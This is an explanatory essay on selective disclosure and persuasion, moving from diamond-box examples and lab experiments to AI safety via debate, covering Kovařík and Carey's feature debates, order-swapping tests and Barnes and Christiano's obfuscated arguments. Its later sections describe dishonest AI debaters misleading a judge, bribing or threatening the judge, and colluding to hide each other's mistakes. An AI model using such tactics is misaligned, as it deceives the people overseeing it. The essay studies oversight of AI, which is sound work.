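The condition about what the seller knows fails easily. Suppose one test settles whether a box holds a diamond, half of sellers have run it, and half of boxes hold diamonds. Sellers whose test finds a diamond show the result. Everyone with an empty box stays silent, as do half of those with a diamond, so a silent seller's box holds a diamond one time in three. Sellers who found their box empty can hide among those who never ran the test. Someone who asks an AI for advice is often in the buyer's position, because she doesn't know what the AI has looked up or worked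 out but left unsaid.

The buyer's scepticism matters just as much. A naive buyer doesn't count the seller's silence against the product, so a seller with three good signs and seven bad ones can show her only the three good ones and leave her 77% confident that the product is good. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) opens with a furnace salesman whose chart shows that one model has a lower projected lifetime cost. A sceptical customer would ask which comparisons he had left off the chart.

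Unravelling does occur to a large extent in the laboratory. Fréchette and colleagues' senders revealed nearly everything when they could withhold the colour of a ball but not lie about it, and when the rule they had announced seldom applied. That game had only two colours and one fact to disclose, and everyone knew that the sender had seen it. *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure* (Wu, 2022) studies disclosure where the persuader may have less convenient evidence, and shows that any equilibrium can be read as a combination of cheap-talk equilibria. Evidence sorts the persuaders into groups, and within each group the judge learns only what cheap talk can convey.

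Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the conventional wisdom that competition between such parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that a judge may not need competition if she is strategically sophisticated and knows which facts matter and what the parties want, because she can then extract everything from one party by being sceptical. The buyer who knows about all ten signs is an example.

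They also found that competition isn't generally enough for a judge who lacks that sophistication or knowledge. If two sellers both earn a commission on the box, both will show its favourable signs, and a naive buyer who listens to both is as badly off as if she had heard one. Even a sceptical buyer won't notice that nobody mentioned the stamp if she has never heard that boxes carry stamps.

Competition leads a naive judge to the right answer if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed and they have time to show everything. Suppose a rival gets paid if the buyer walks away, and shows her the seven unfavourable signs after the seller has shown the three favourable ones. She multiplies all ten likelihood ratios and gets 0.20, which is correct. She doesn't need a theory of either party's motives, or to know beforehand how many signs there are.

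Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can also help in this way if the judge is trying to advance the parties' welfare. When she is about to make the wrong choice for them, at least one party would do better under the right one, so that party has a reason to supply the missing facts. Collina and colleagues make a similar argument about AI advisers with different biases. In other settings, a judge needs both competition and sophisticated scepticism.

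Yudkowsky thinks two opposed arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer when there are two boxes. He doubts that this extends to questions with many sides, where the right answer may be one that neither arguer has a reason to propose.

### The best of many draws

In practice, persuaders and judges seldom have time to go through all the evidence. In the box example, the seller's freedom to choose makes his three signs less useful. If the three signs are picked at random and the buyer goes with the majority, she is right 65% of the time. If the seller picks them, her best strategy is to believe him only when he shows three favourable ones, which makes her right 58% of the time.

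*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that selection can add information. In its basic model, a persuader takes several measurements of something, such as the effect of a drug. Each measurement is the true effect plus random noise. He shows the judge only the highest one, and she knows how many he took.

Suppose the true effect is either 0 or 1, with equal probability, and the judge has to say which. The noise follows one of three standard distributions, each in its usual unit of scale. Working out her best rule in each case gives these rates of success:

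| Distribution of the noise | Judge sees one random measurement | Judge sees the highest of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69% | 81% |
| Gumbel | 68% | 68% |
| Exponential | 82% | 69% |

Choosing the highest measurement pushes the number up, which does no harm to a judge who expects it, because she can subtract the average inflation. It also changes how much the number varies, which can help or hurt her. Normal noise rarely produces very large values, so the highest of ten measurements is usually close to its average, roughly 1.5 standard deviations above the truth. Its own standard deviation is only 0.59, compared with 1 for a single measurement, so after subtracting 1.5 the judge has a better estimate than one random measurement would have given her.

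Exponential noise has a much thicker upper tail, so the highest of ten measurements might be a little above the others or far above them. The highest has a standard deviation of about 1.25, compared with 1 for a single measurement, so it gives the judge a worse estimate even after she subtracts the inflation.

The Gumbel distribution lies exactly between these cases. Write *F*(*ε*) for the probability that the noise is below *ε*. The highest of *k* measurements has noise below *ε* only if all of them do, so its distribution is *F*(*ε*) multiplied by itself *k* times. For the Gumbel, *F*(*ε*) = exp(−exp(−*ε*)), and

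*F*(*ε*)ᵏ = *F*(*ε* − log *k*)

With Gumbel noise, the highest of *k* measurements is therefore distributed like a single one with log *k* added, so a judge who subtracts log *k* learns as much as she would from a single measurement. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that, in general, the effect of taking more measurements depends on the shape of log(−log *F*), where *F* is the cumulative distribution function of the noise. For Gumbel noise this is a straight line. If it bends downwards, as it does for normal noise, more measurements always help the judge, and if it bends upwards, as it does for exponential noise, they always harm her. This holds for any decision in which a higher true value calls for a higher action, and a similar condition covers a persuader who shows the highest few measurements instead of one.

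If the noise is normal, the judge can learn the truth completely from the highest measurement as the number of measurements grows without limit. If the noise is exponential, her information shrinks towards what she would get from a single measurement with Gumbel noise.

Unlike these measurements, each sign on the box is either favourable or unfavourable. With ten signs to choose from, almost every seller can find three favourable ones, and he can't show that his are any better than another seller's. A measurement can take any value, so the highest of ten still varies with the truth, and the judge can learn from it. A judge of arguments would be in a similar position if she could grade their strength finely and knew how strong the best argument for a false claim usually is. If she can only sort arguments into good and bad, her position is closer to the buyer's. The same distinction matters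 when AI debaters write many drafts and submit the most persuasive one.

Di Tillio and colleagues draw practical advice from this. In the French *agrégation*, an examination for teaching posts, candidates draw a couple of subjects at random and talk about the one they prefer. Examiners may learn more or less from this than from a compulsory subject, depending on how performance varies between subjects. A judge who finds evidence tiring to read may also gain by agreeing to look at only one item. If the persuader can gather evidence easily and the noise is like the normal distribution, he will gather a lot to find a good item, and she gets most of the benefit of his work with little reading. Under these conditions she can do better than if he showed her everything, which is what unravelling would lead to.

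The judge can make the subtraction only if she knows about the selection. In the normal case, suppose she mistakes the highest of ten measurements for a single random one. She then says the drug works whenever the number is above 0.5, which happens for nearly every useless drug too, so she is right 51% of the time instead of 81%. She also tends to do worse when she is unsure how many measurements the persuader took, as the 2018 version of *Strategic Sample Selection* explains, though she may still do better than with one random measurement.

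In that version, however, a judge who is strongly inclined to reject can gain from selection she doesn't know about. Suppose only 1 drug in 13 works, and she considers accepting a bad drug and rejecting a good one equally bad. With one random measurement of each drug, her best rule is to accept those that score above about 3. Out of 1,300 drugs, she would accept about 2 of the 100 that work and 2 of the 1,200 that don't. If somebody secretly shows her the highest of ten measurements instead, the same rule makes her accept about 21 that work and 16 that don't. Her standard was so high that inflating the numbers effectively lowered it to a more sensible level.

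Selection may also help because the persuader knows what the judge cares about. A seller with time for only one fact helps the buyer if he picks one that matters to her. Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani (2019), in *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure*, study companies and political campaigns that use personal data to decide what to tell each person, and show that both sides can benefit.

### How people allow for selection

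Researchers often choose where to run a trial, and may already know something about the possible sites. In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, Degan, Li and Xie (2019) mention Opower, an American energy-saving programme that looked significantly more effective at its first ten trial sites than at the next 101. They studied a simple version of the problem in a laboratory in Montreal.

Each project had two bins, each red or blue with equal probability. A red bin was worth 50 points and a blue one nothing. One player, the researcher, chose a bin to open and earned 100 points if the other player, the evaluator, accepted the project. Evaluators who accepted got the value of both bins instead of a sum of 10, 40 or 70 points. In the first half of each session, researchers chose blindly. In the second half, they secretly saw the colour of one bin before choosing.

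A researcher who has seen a red bin should open it, and one who has seen a blue bin should try the other. Researchers did this 84% of the time, and a third of them did it in every round.

If the researcher always does this, an evaluator sees blue only when both bins are blue, so blue means the project is worth nothing. She sees red in the other three cases, which are equally likely. The project is worth 100 points in one of them and 50 in the other two, so it is worth 67 on average. A naive evaluator thinks the hidden bin is still a coin toss, so she values the project at 75 after red and 25 after blue. She therefore acts differently from a selection-aware evaluator in only two situations, after red with 70 points at stake and after blue with 10 points at stake. In both, the naive evaluator accepts and the selection-aware one refuses.

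The evaluators' behaviour in those two situations fell between the predictions. Some of them played against a computer that always followed the best strategy, and the rest against people:

| Situation | Researcher is | Accepted when the choice was blind | Accepted when the researcher had seen a bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red bin, 70 points at stake | A person | 51% | 46% |
| Red bin, 70 points at stake | A computer | 65% | 46% |
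| Blue bin, 10 points at stake | A person | 60% | 43% |
| Blue bin, 10 points at stake | A computer | 88% | 37% |

A perfect reasoner who cares only about average earnings would go from 100% to 0% in every row. The evaluators moved in that direction but not nearly as far, and when they faced people the changes weren't statistically significant.

The figures probably overstate how naive the evaluators were. Even when the choice was blind, so there was no selection to allow for, only about half of the evaluators facing human researchers gave up 70 points for a project worth 75 on average. Some of the gap between theory and behaviour must therefore come from caution or carelessness. The human researchers followed the best strategy only 84% of the time, which made a blue bin worth about 12 points, so giving up 10 points for one was reasonable. The computer always followed the best strategy, though,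 and evaluators still gave up 10 points for a worthless project 37% of the time. Practice could also account for some of the change, since the blind half always came first.

Selection sometimes raised the evaluators' payoff. With 40 points at stake, they want to accept any project with at least one red bin, and a researcher who has looked at one bin can show red in exactly those cases. In theory, this raises the average payoff from 57.5 to 60, as much as an evaluator would earn by opening both bins. Degan and colleagues estimated from the players' choices that it rose from 54.2 to 57.3. With 70 points at stake, the estimated payoff fell from 69.9 to 68.4, though evaluators could have kept 70 by refusing every project.

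Private information should have hurt researchers when 10 or 70 points were at stake, because an evaluator who took into account that they were choosing what to show would have discounted it. In practice, researchers did no worse with private information at 10 points, and at 70 points they won acceptance 34% of the time with it and 29% without it.

The model behind this experiment comes from a 2017 paper by Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, also called *Persuasion Bias in Science*. The paper covers other ways to manipulate a trial. When accepting is costly enough, the judge loses if the researcher picks subjects by how well the treatment works on them, or reports results selectively. She gains if he uses what he knows about patients' health without treatment to decide who gets treated. So even with yes-or-no evidence, the effect on the judge depends on the kind of selection.

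### What a weak case is worth

A case built for a predetermined conclusion can be evidence for it, though some people conclude otherwise from the clever arguer. The arguer's choice of conclusion is no evidence that it is true, but finding good arguments for it is evidence if they are harder to find for false claims. In the seller's case this evidence is weak. A seller with a diamond finds three favourable signs 99% of the time and a seller with an empty box finds them 83% of the time, which gives the selection-aware buyer's ratio of 1.19.

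The ratio falls from 1.19 to 1.004 when the seller can search twenty signs instead of ten. A more capable persuader may also lower it by finding better arguments for whichever side he argues. The judge then learns much more from his failures than from his successes.

Suppose the seller has time to show three signs but, after checking all ten, finds only two favourable ones to show. Both are true, and each is more common on boxes with diamonds, so a naive buyer would raise their probability of diamonds from 50% to 69%. But a seller finds exactly two favourable signs 12% of the time if the box is empty and only 1% of the time if it has diamonds, so a selection-aware buyer would lower theirs to 8%.

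Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, develops this idea in *Biased information as anti-information* (2012), a set of notes that he gives a confidence rating of "unlikely". He was responding to the "backfire effect", which the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported in 2010. In some of their experiments, people who read a correction to a false political belief came to believe it more strongly. Branwen points out that this response may be reasonable, though most readers of the research took it as a sign of irrationality. If people expect an opponent to lead with his best argument, they can infer from a weak one that he has nothing better, and may reasonably become more confident that he is wrong.

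The notes include a worked example from an online conversation. Arguments for a claim vary in quality, with an average of 1.05 if the claim is true, 0.95 if it is false, and a standard deviation of 0.2 in both cases. An arguer shows his best four, which have qualities of 1.10, 1.09, 1.08 and 1.07. All four are above average even for a true claim, and a judge who ignores how he selected them would give them a combined likelihood ratio of about 2.3 in favor of the claim. If she knows he picked them from ten, the ratio is 0.40, and her belief in the claim falls from 50% to 28%, because at least one of ten arguments for a true claim would probably have been much better. If she knows he had only six to choose from, the ratio is 1.29, and the same four arguments support the claim.

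A poor argument shows that good ones are scarce only if the speaker looked for good ones, could recognise them and wanted to use them. Many people who argue about politics lead with whatever they feel most strongly about. A listener who wrongly assumes that every opponent has done their best may dismiss a sound position because she heard it from someone who argues badly.

The backfire effect may also be rare. Branwen's notes quote a 2017 study by Kathryn Haglin that failed to reproduce it for beliefs about flu vaccines, and Haglin lists other studies that found no such effect. The calculation shows that backfire can be rational, but there is little sign that this explains how most people respond to corrections.

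### Whether anyone can do this perfectly

The buyer could calculate her 54% because she knew the seller's rule and could list everything he might have said. Abram Demski, who studies theories of rational agency, has argued that in general no reasoner can update perfectly on what a speaker chooses to say, even if the speaker is honest.

Suppose a listener, Alice, is sure that a speaker, Carol, says only true things, and is open-minded about which true things Carol will choose to say. Carol begins an endless recitation, one at a time, of every statement that follows from the standard axioms of arithmetic. One of Alice's hypotheses is that Carol is doing exactly this. Its predictions keep being correct, so Alice eventually gives it a probability above 50%.

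At that point, Alice must think it more likely than not that Carol will state any given theorem. Because she trusts Carol, she must also think each theorem is more likely than not to be true, even if Carol hasn't stated it yet. If her beliefs are consistent, she must give every statement that the axioms disprove a probability below 50%. Anyone could then tell provable statements from disprovable ones by asking Alice for her probabilities. But logicians have proved that no computer program can do that, so Alice can't be a computer program, or any other reasoner that a computer could imitate, unless one of the other assumptions is false.

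Critics replied that the trouble comes from requiring Alice to see at once everything her hypothesis implies, and has little to do with honesty or filtering. They argued that a listener who isn't more powerful than the speaker can't have a perfect model of the speaker, so she can't know exactly why the speaker said one thing and not another. Demski answered that the standard Bayesian account leaves no room for a hypothesis that implies something its holder doesn't yet believe. He added that each assumption alone is compatible with Alice having a perfect model of Carol among her hypotheses, and that only the combination is impossible. But he accepted that the result is more about the limits of Bayesian reasoning in logic than about filtered evidence.

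The result is no obstacle to the buyer, who faces only one seller and ten signs. Alice can still get a good approximation, for instance by working out only some of what her hypotheses imply. The result matters more for a person listening to an AI that knows far more than she does, because she can't list what else it might have said. She can still judge the AI by its track record, which requires answers that someone can check but doesn't require a model of how the AI chooses its words.

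## Two debaters before a judge who can hear only a few facts

A rival who shows the seven unfavourable signs can correct a naive buyer's belief about the box, but only if the buyer has time for all ten signs. Suppose she has time for only three from each side. The seller shows his three good signs, the rival shows three of the bad ones, and they cancel out. Her belief stays at 50%, although all ten signs would have lowered it to 16%.

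Kovařík and Carey studied this problem for debates between AI systems. In their debate game, a world is picked at random from a known range of possibilities, and both debaters see which one it is. They hear a question about it and choose their answers at the same time. Then they argue in turn until the debate ends, and the judge may run one check on what they have said. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and the answer with the higher score becomes the outcome.

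The debate error is the distance between the outcome and the true answer. A debate is truth-promoting if the error is zero in every possible world when both debaters play optimally. Weaker versions of this definition allow a fixed amount of error or average the error over worlds. All of these definitions assume optimal play, so real systems may do better or worse.

### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey simplify the game to get results. In a feature debate, the world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. An argument reveals the true value of one feature that is still hidden. Each debater gets *N* turns, so the judge hears the values of 2*N* features before forming a final belief about the answer.

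The debaters score by how close their answers are to that belief:

first debater's score = |belief − second answer| − |belief − first answer|

If the debaters answer 0.9 and 0.4 and the judge ends at 0.7, the first debater scores 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and the second scores −0.1. The truth doesn't appear in the formula, so it can affect the scores only through the facts that reach the judge.

The debaters can't lie about a feature. Kovařík and Carey argue that this restriction loses little, because an opponent could point out a lie and the judge could check the feature and penalise the liar. Their argument depends on the judge being able to check. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) analysed debates where the judge can't check the debaters' messages, a form of cheap talk. They proved that opposition alone then doesn't guarantee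 that the judge learns anything, because the debaters can settle into an equilibrium where their messages are unrelated to the truth, though better equilibria may also exist. They also had pairs of language models debate whether another model's answer contained a mistake. In four of six pairings, the competitive debate did worse than the better model of the pair working alone, by 14 to 45 points on a 100-point measure that gives most weight to catching errors.

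The judge in a feature debate knows how common each kind of world is and updates on every fact without error. However, Kovařík and Carey explicitly assume that the judge doesn't account for the debaters choosing which facts to reveal. Some of the failures below would disappear if the judge did.

The debater who gave the higher answer wants to raise the judge's belief, and the other wants to lower it. The last speaker has an advantage because the other debater can't respond. Call the judge's final belief "low" if the debater trying to lower it speaks last, and "high" if the debater trying to raise it does. Kovařík and Carey prove that the best answers are exactly those between low and high. If chance decides who speaks first, an answer a distance *d* outside this range loses *d* points on average to any answer inside it. The debate is therefore truth-promoting only if low and high both equal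 the truth.

This happens whenever the answer depends on at most *N* features. Either debater alone can then reveal all of them, and the opponent can't prevent it. Both know the judge will reach the truth, so both give the true answer at the start.

The guarantee no longer holds once the answer depends on *N* + 1 features. The error can then be 1, the largest possible, in the worst world, and for some questions it averages one half over all worlds.

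### Three kinds of question that defeat the debaters

Suppose the question is whether all ten fire doors in a building work, and the judge gives each door an even chance of working. A debater can prove that a door is broken in one turn, but needs ten turns to prove that all ten work. If she has only seven turns, she can show seven working doors, while her opponent uses his turns on irrelevant facts. The judge is left with a 12.5% chance that the other three doors all work, so 12.5% is the best answer for both debaters to give, even though both know that every door works.

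Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because one side needs a longer argument than the other. The error is close to its maximum when each condition is unlikely in advance. If each door had only a 1% chance of working, a judge who had heard that nine of the ten work would still think it 99% likely that the last one doesn't.

Under the same conditions, the unravelling argument implies that a judge who accounts for how debaters select facts could settle this question after the opponent's first turn. An opponent with a broken door to show would have shown it instead of talking about carpets.

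The second kind of question involves parity, whether a count is odd or even. Suppose ten switches control a staircase light, and flipping any of them turns it on or off. The light is on if an odd number of switches are up. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, a judge who has heard about nine of them is still at 50%, because the tenth could go either way. When each debater has nine turns, either can keep the judge at 50% by not mentioning any switches, because the other can reveal at most nine. Both therefore answer 50%, so the judge isn't misled but learns nothing. Since the light is either on or off, the error is always one half.

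Parity can also make the judge's belief swing. Suppose the judge thinks each switch has only a 1% chance of being up, when all ten are up. At first, the judge gives a 9% chance that the light is on. When a debater reveals that one switch is up, the probability jumps to 92%, because the judge expects the rest to be down. A second raised switch takes it to 7% and a third to 93%. The judge is confident every time, and whoever speaks last wins. If the judge's expectations were accurate, this case would almost never arise, since ten raised switches would have a probability of one in a hundred billion billion, but a judge with mistaken expectations might meet it often.

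The third kind involves objections that are true but have an answer, like the passport problem in Irving and colleagues' holiday debate. Suppose the judge initially thought there was a 1% chance that such an obstacle existed, and a 1% chance that it had a remedy. The obstacle barely affects the judge's belief until a debater raises it. After that, the judge's belief that the trip is possible drops to 1% or less, and the opponent has to use a turn on the remedy to restore it.

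If explaining the remedy takes three facts, an objection that takes one turn to make takes three turns to answer. A debater with six turns could answer two such objections, but would have no turns left to make a case and would lose to a third objection. This can happen even though every statement in the debate is true and the judge updates correctly on each one.

### Facts that count separately

Debate does better if each fact supports one side by an amount that doesn't depend on the other facts. Formally, the facts must be independent of one another once we know whether the claim is true. Survey responses from unconnected people come close to meeting this condition, and people often weigh pros and cons this way when they choose a car.

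Likelihood ratios then multiply, as they did for the signs on the box. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The weight of a fact is the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio, and log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so

log-odds after hearing a fact = log-odds before + weight of the fact

Because a fact's weight doesn't depend on what the judge has already heard, each debater does best by showing the *N* heaviest facts on their own side, whatever the opponent does and whoever goes first. If a debater runs out, they can fill their turns with irrelevant facts, which weigh nothing. The judge therefore finishes at

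final log-odds = prior log-odds + the *N* strongest points for − the *N* strongest points against

The order of speaking makes no difference, so low and high are the same and both debaters give the same answer.

For example, a claim might start at even odds, with three points in its favour, each of weight 1, and one against it, of weight 1.5. A weight of 1 multiplies the odds of the side it supports by about 2.7, and a weight of 1.5 by about 4.5.

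| Turns for each debater | Final log-odds | Judge's belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | 38% |
| 2 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 62% |
| 3 | 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 | 82% |

Kovařík and Carey count 82% as the true answer here because all the evidence together supports that level of belief, though the claim itself could still be false. In a debate with one turn each, the side with a single strong point beats the side with more evidence in total, and both debaters answer 38%. The error comes from the facts nobody had time to mention, which have a total weight of 2.

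A longer debate doesn't always leave the judge with a more accurate belief. Suppose the points for a claim weigh 1 and 1, and the points against it weigh 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The full evidence is balanced, so the correct belief is 50%. The judge is at 50% after one turn each, moves to 62% after two, and returns to 50% after three.

If the debaters show their strongest points first, the judge can calculate limits on the error before the debate is over. Suppose the judge knows that only four facts bear on the claim in the table. After one turn each, two of them are still hidden, and neither can weigh more than 1 for the claim or 1.5 against it. The full evidence must then support a belief between 3% and 82%. In the second round, the debater arguing against the claim says something irrelevant, which shows that this debater has no more points. At most one relevant fact is still hidden, and it must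 favour the claim, so the range shrinks to between 62% and 82%. To work this out, the judge has to think about why the debaters chose their facts, which the naive judge doesn't do when forming a belief.

A judge can also stop early without much risk if each feature matters less than the one before. In one version of the model, each argument halves the range in which a feature's value could lie. The first feature can change the answer by at most a half, the second by at most a quarter, and so on. A debater who divides their turns sensibly between the features can then hold the error to at most 0.11 after 15 rounds and 0.02 after 36, whatever the opponent does. But someone has to know beforehand that the features' importance falls off in this way.

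### Swapping the order of speaking

Whoever sets up a debate usually doesn't know the true answer, so they can't measure the error directly. Kovařík and Carey suggest instead running the debate twice, with the same question and answers, and swapping who speaks last. If the judge's final belief changes a lot, the debate is probably not leading the judge to the truth.

If the judge ends up 90% sure of a claim when the debaters speak in one order and 10% sure when they speak in the other, the two beliefs are 80 points apart, so at least one of them is 40 points or more from the true answer. Comparing the two orders would immediately catch the problem on the staircase where all ten switches were up, because whoever speaks last leaves the judge more than 90% sure of their side.

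Irving and colleagues' experiment with hidden digits gives some idea of how the test might work in practice. It was close to a feature debate, since the debaters couldn't lie about the pixels they revealed. The judge, a neural network, had learned to recognise digits from randomly chosen pixels, so it was naive in Kovařík and Carey's sense. In one design, the liar had to name a false digit at the start. In the other, the liar named nothing and won if the judge picked any wrong digit. The honest debater won this often:

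| Design | Honest debater speaks first | Honest debater speaks second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar names a digit, 6 pixels | 87.4% | 90.4% | 88.9% |
| Liar names a digit, 4 pixels | 83.8% | 86.7% | 85.2% |
| Liar names nothing, 6 pixels | 67.4% | 81.5% | 74.4% |
| Liar names nothing, 4 pixels | 51.0% | 68.4% | 59.7% |

Speaking second gave an advantage of about 3 points in the two accurate designs and 14 to 17 points in the two inaccurate ones. Someone who didn't know the digits could have identified the inaccurate designs from the effect of order alone.

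Passing the test is much weaker evidence. In the best design the order hardly mattered, yet the judge was still wrong about 11% of the images. The successful lies were mostly about 8s and 9s, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that let debaters reveal only bright pixels, so an honest debater couldn't show a dark spot where an 8 would have been bright. The test can miss similar problems in the theoretical examples. Seven working fire doors leave the judge at 12.5% in either order, the evenly balanced switches always leave 50%, and the one-turn debate about independent facts ends at 38% whoever starts.

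With human judges, the advantage may go to the first speaker, as Kovařík and Carey expected might happen if early arguments frame later ones. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had people judge AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In the debates without added rhetoric, 75% of judges were right when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 32% when that debater spoke second. Part of this large gap may come from the stories, because each of the four had a fixed order of speaking and some were much harder than others. A proper test would run each story in both orders.

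### Judges who set a rule in advance

Economists studied short debates before AI researchers did. In *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2000), five equally important facts bear on a decision, and each favours one of two debaters. The judge wants to side with the debater favoured by at least three facts, but can hear only two of them. There are 32 possible combinations of facts.

Suppose the judge hears one debater and accepts any two favourable facts. The debater then wins wrongly in the ten cases where exactly two of the five facts are on his side. The judge can do better by numbering the facts and announcing that both must come from the first three, or both from the last two. A debater with three favourable facts can always meet this condition, because at least two of them must be in the same group. A debater with only two can meet it in just four of the ten cases. The rule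 cuts the number of mistakes from ten to four without changing the weight of any fact.

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that the best arrangement is for one debater to present a fact and the other to reply. Under the best rules, whether a reply succeeds depends on which fact it answers, even though the facts are unrelated and equally important. People seem to have a similar instinct. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 62 students in Tel Aviv to imagine that an opponent had shown that education was getting worse in Amsterdam, and to reply with one city where it had improved. The students could choose Mexico City, Manila, Cairo or Brussels, and 78% chose Brussels.

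A judge can use such a rule to find out how many facts each side could have shown. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) describes a politician who wants to know whether raising the minimum wage has tended to go with higher or lower productivity. One economist argues for each view, and the politician has time to check four historical examples from each. Of 40 past increases, 32 support one side and 8 support the other. Both economists can find four, so a naive judge hears four examples for each side and learns nothing.

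Now suppose the politician first ranks every possible set of four examples at random, and promises to side with whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The economist with 32 examples can make 35,960 different sets and the one with 8 can make only 70, so the weaker side has the highest-ranked set in about one debate in 500. Even an irrelevant preference, such as one for countries with seven letters in their names, would also help the politician pick the side with more examples, because that side is more likely to have one that fits.

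These rules make use of selection, but the judge has to commit to the rule being used, be able to check every example, and know that the side with more examples is right. Heckett and Conitzer also show that even working out whether an error-free rule exists can take an impractical amount of computation.

### Claims that one check can refute

Kovařík and Carey name a more basic limitation of their model, which is that real debaters do more than reveal one fact at a time. They also make broad claims, which an opponent can attack at their weakest point. In Kovařík and Carey's example, the judge must decide whether an image shows a dog or a cat but can look at only one pixel. One debater says that a brown patch in the middle is the dog's ear, and the other says that it is a collar on a white cat. Each statement commits the speaker to something, and the debate continues until someone contradicts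 an earlier statement or makes a claim specific enough for the judge to check with the single pixel.

Irving and colleagues built a website where people could play this game, and found in informal play that the liar usually lost. In their hypothetical example, Alice truthfully says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit there is an eye, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would continue to the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob needs a new lie to explain why it doesn't, and each lie has to fit everything he has already said.

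Claims like these would remove all three failures above. The debater who knows that all ten fire doors work can say so and challenge her opponent to name one that doesn't. The judge then checks only that door, so one exchange replaces ten turns. A debater faced with a string of objections can claim that every one has a remedy, and her opponent has to pick the one whose remedy he thinks fails.

The saving is larger still for parity. Suppose a light has a thousand switches. In a feature debate, somebody needs a thousand turns. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a method in which Alice instead goes through the switches in order and writes down, after each one, whether the number raised so far is odd or even. Bob either accepts the whole list or points to one entry that doesn't follow from the one before. The judge reads about ten yes-or-no digits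 to find which entry Bob means, then checks it by reading that entry, the previous one and the switch in question, for a total of about 13 digits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any question that a circuit of simple logical steps can answer, the judge need read only about log₂(number of steps) + 3 digits.

So the result that *N* features need *N* turns depends on the kinds of argument the debaters may use. Kovařík and Carey meant their three questions as simple examples of problems that might recur in other forms. Whatever the rules, some claims might still need more explanation than a judge will sit through. Kovařík and Carey also expected commitments and broad claims to be critical to debate's success, and suggested modelling them as a network of linked statements, but didn't develop such a model.

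Their other reservations concern the judge and the debaters. A judge may start from the wrong prior. In the example with independent facts, a judge who began at 10% instead of 50% would finish at 33% instead of 82%, even after hearing every point. A stronger debater may win with the worse answer, and a losing debater may complicate the debate on purpose, hoping to win by luck. Debaters might also threaten or bribe the judge, who would only need to believe that they could follow through. If the rules reward both debaters at once, for example because both answers look good, each has a reason to keep quiet about the other's mistakes. As one remedy, Kovařík and Carey consider a second debate about whether a debater argued fairly, but they warn that this might be harder to judge than the original question.

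The running-tally method works only if Bob can find the bad entry, because the judge never sees most of what Alice writes. With a thousand switches he can check them all, but in a long argument about a hard question, the honest debater may be unable to find the flaw.

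## Arguments too long for anyone to check

The 2018 proposal assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power and so could find the flaw in any false argument. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that people debating physics questions in front of human judges couldn't always do so. Even with rules against evasive and ambiguous answers, a dishonest debater could build a long argument from plausible steps, a few of them false. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was wrong, so some step had to be wrong too, but couldn't say which. Often the dishonest debater didn't know either. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

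Suppose Alice gives a 100-step argument whose conclusion holds only if every step is true, and the judge has time to check one step. If her opponent, Bob, knows which step is false, he names it and the judge sees that he is right. If he doesn't know, the judge can only check a step at random. A sound argument always passes this random check, and an argument with one false step passes 99% of the time. The likelihood ratio of a pass is therefore 1/0.99, or about 1.01, which raises the judge's confidence that the argument is sound from 50% to only 50.3%. If the judge accepts every argument that passes, Alice's truth advantage is one percentage point.

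Checking more steps helps slowly:

| Steps checked, all found true | Chance that an argument with one false step gets this far | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the argument is sound, from an even prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1.01 | 50.3% |
| 10 | 90% | 1.11 | 53% |
| 50 | 50% | 2 | 67% |
| 95 | 5% | 20 | 95% |

Bob's claim that there must be a mistake somewhere doesn't help the judge, because a dishonest Bob would say the same about a sound argument.

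### Why the judge can't just distrust long arguments

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with a debate over whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes, has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater runs a quick test that shows it does, without finding them, and offers a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that there are no factors below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number, and nobody has published a practical way to do that. The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the proof of the test contains a mistake, without saying where.

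They don't think this particular trick would work. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor, so an opponent who can't find a mistake is probably wrong. But they could construct arguments of this kind for every physics question they were studying, including one about an iceberg and another about a ball on a string, and they saw no general feature that distinguished these arguments from honest ones.

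Their recipe starts with an answer that the debater has to defend. The debater picks a related claim that would be useful as a premise, and that is probably true if the answer is right but has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues for that claim, then repeats the process. If the answer is wrong, the debater can soon assume many false premises, which makes the answer easy to defend.

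Honest arguments can look just as unwieldy. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of the honest argument on one question, it already contained about 30 claims. The debaters never disagreed by more than about four percentage points on any final step, so the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a step to favour the honest side. An honest expert who reached the answer through experience may also have to give a layperson a step-by-step argument that looks nothing like the expert's own reasoning.

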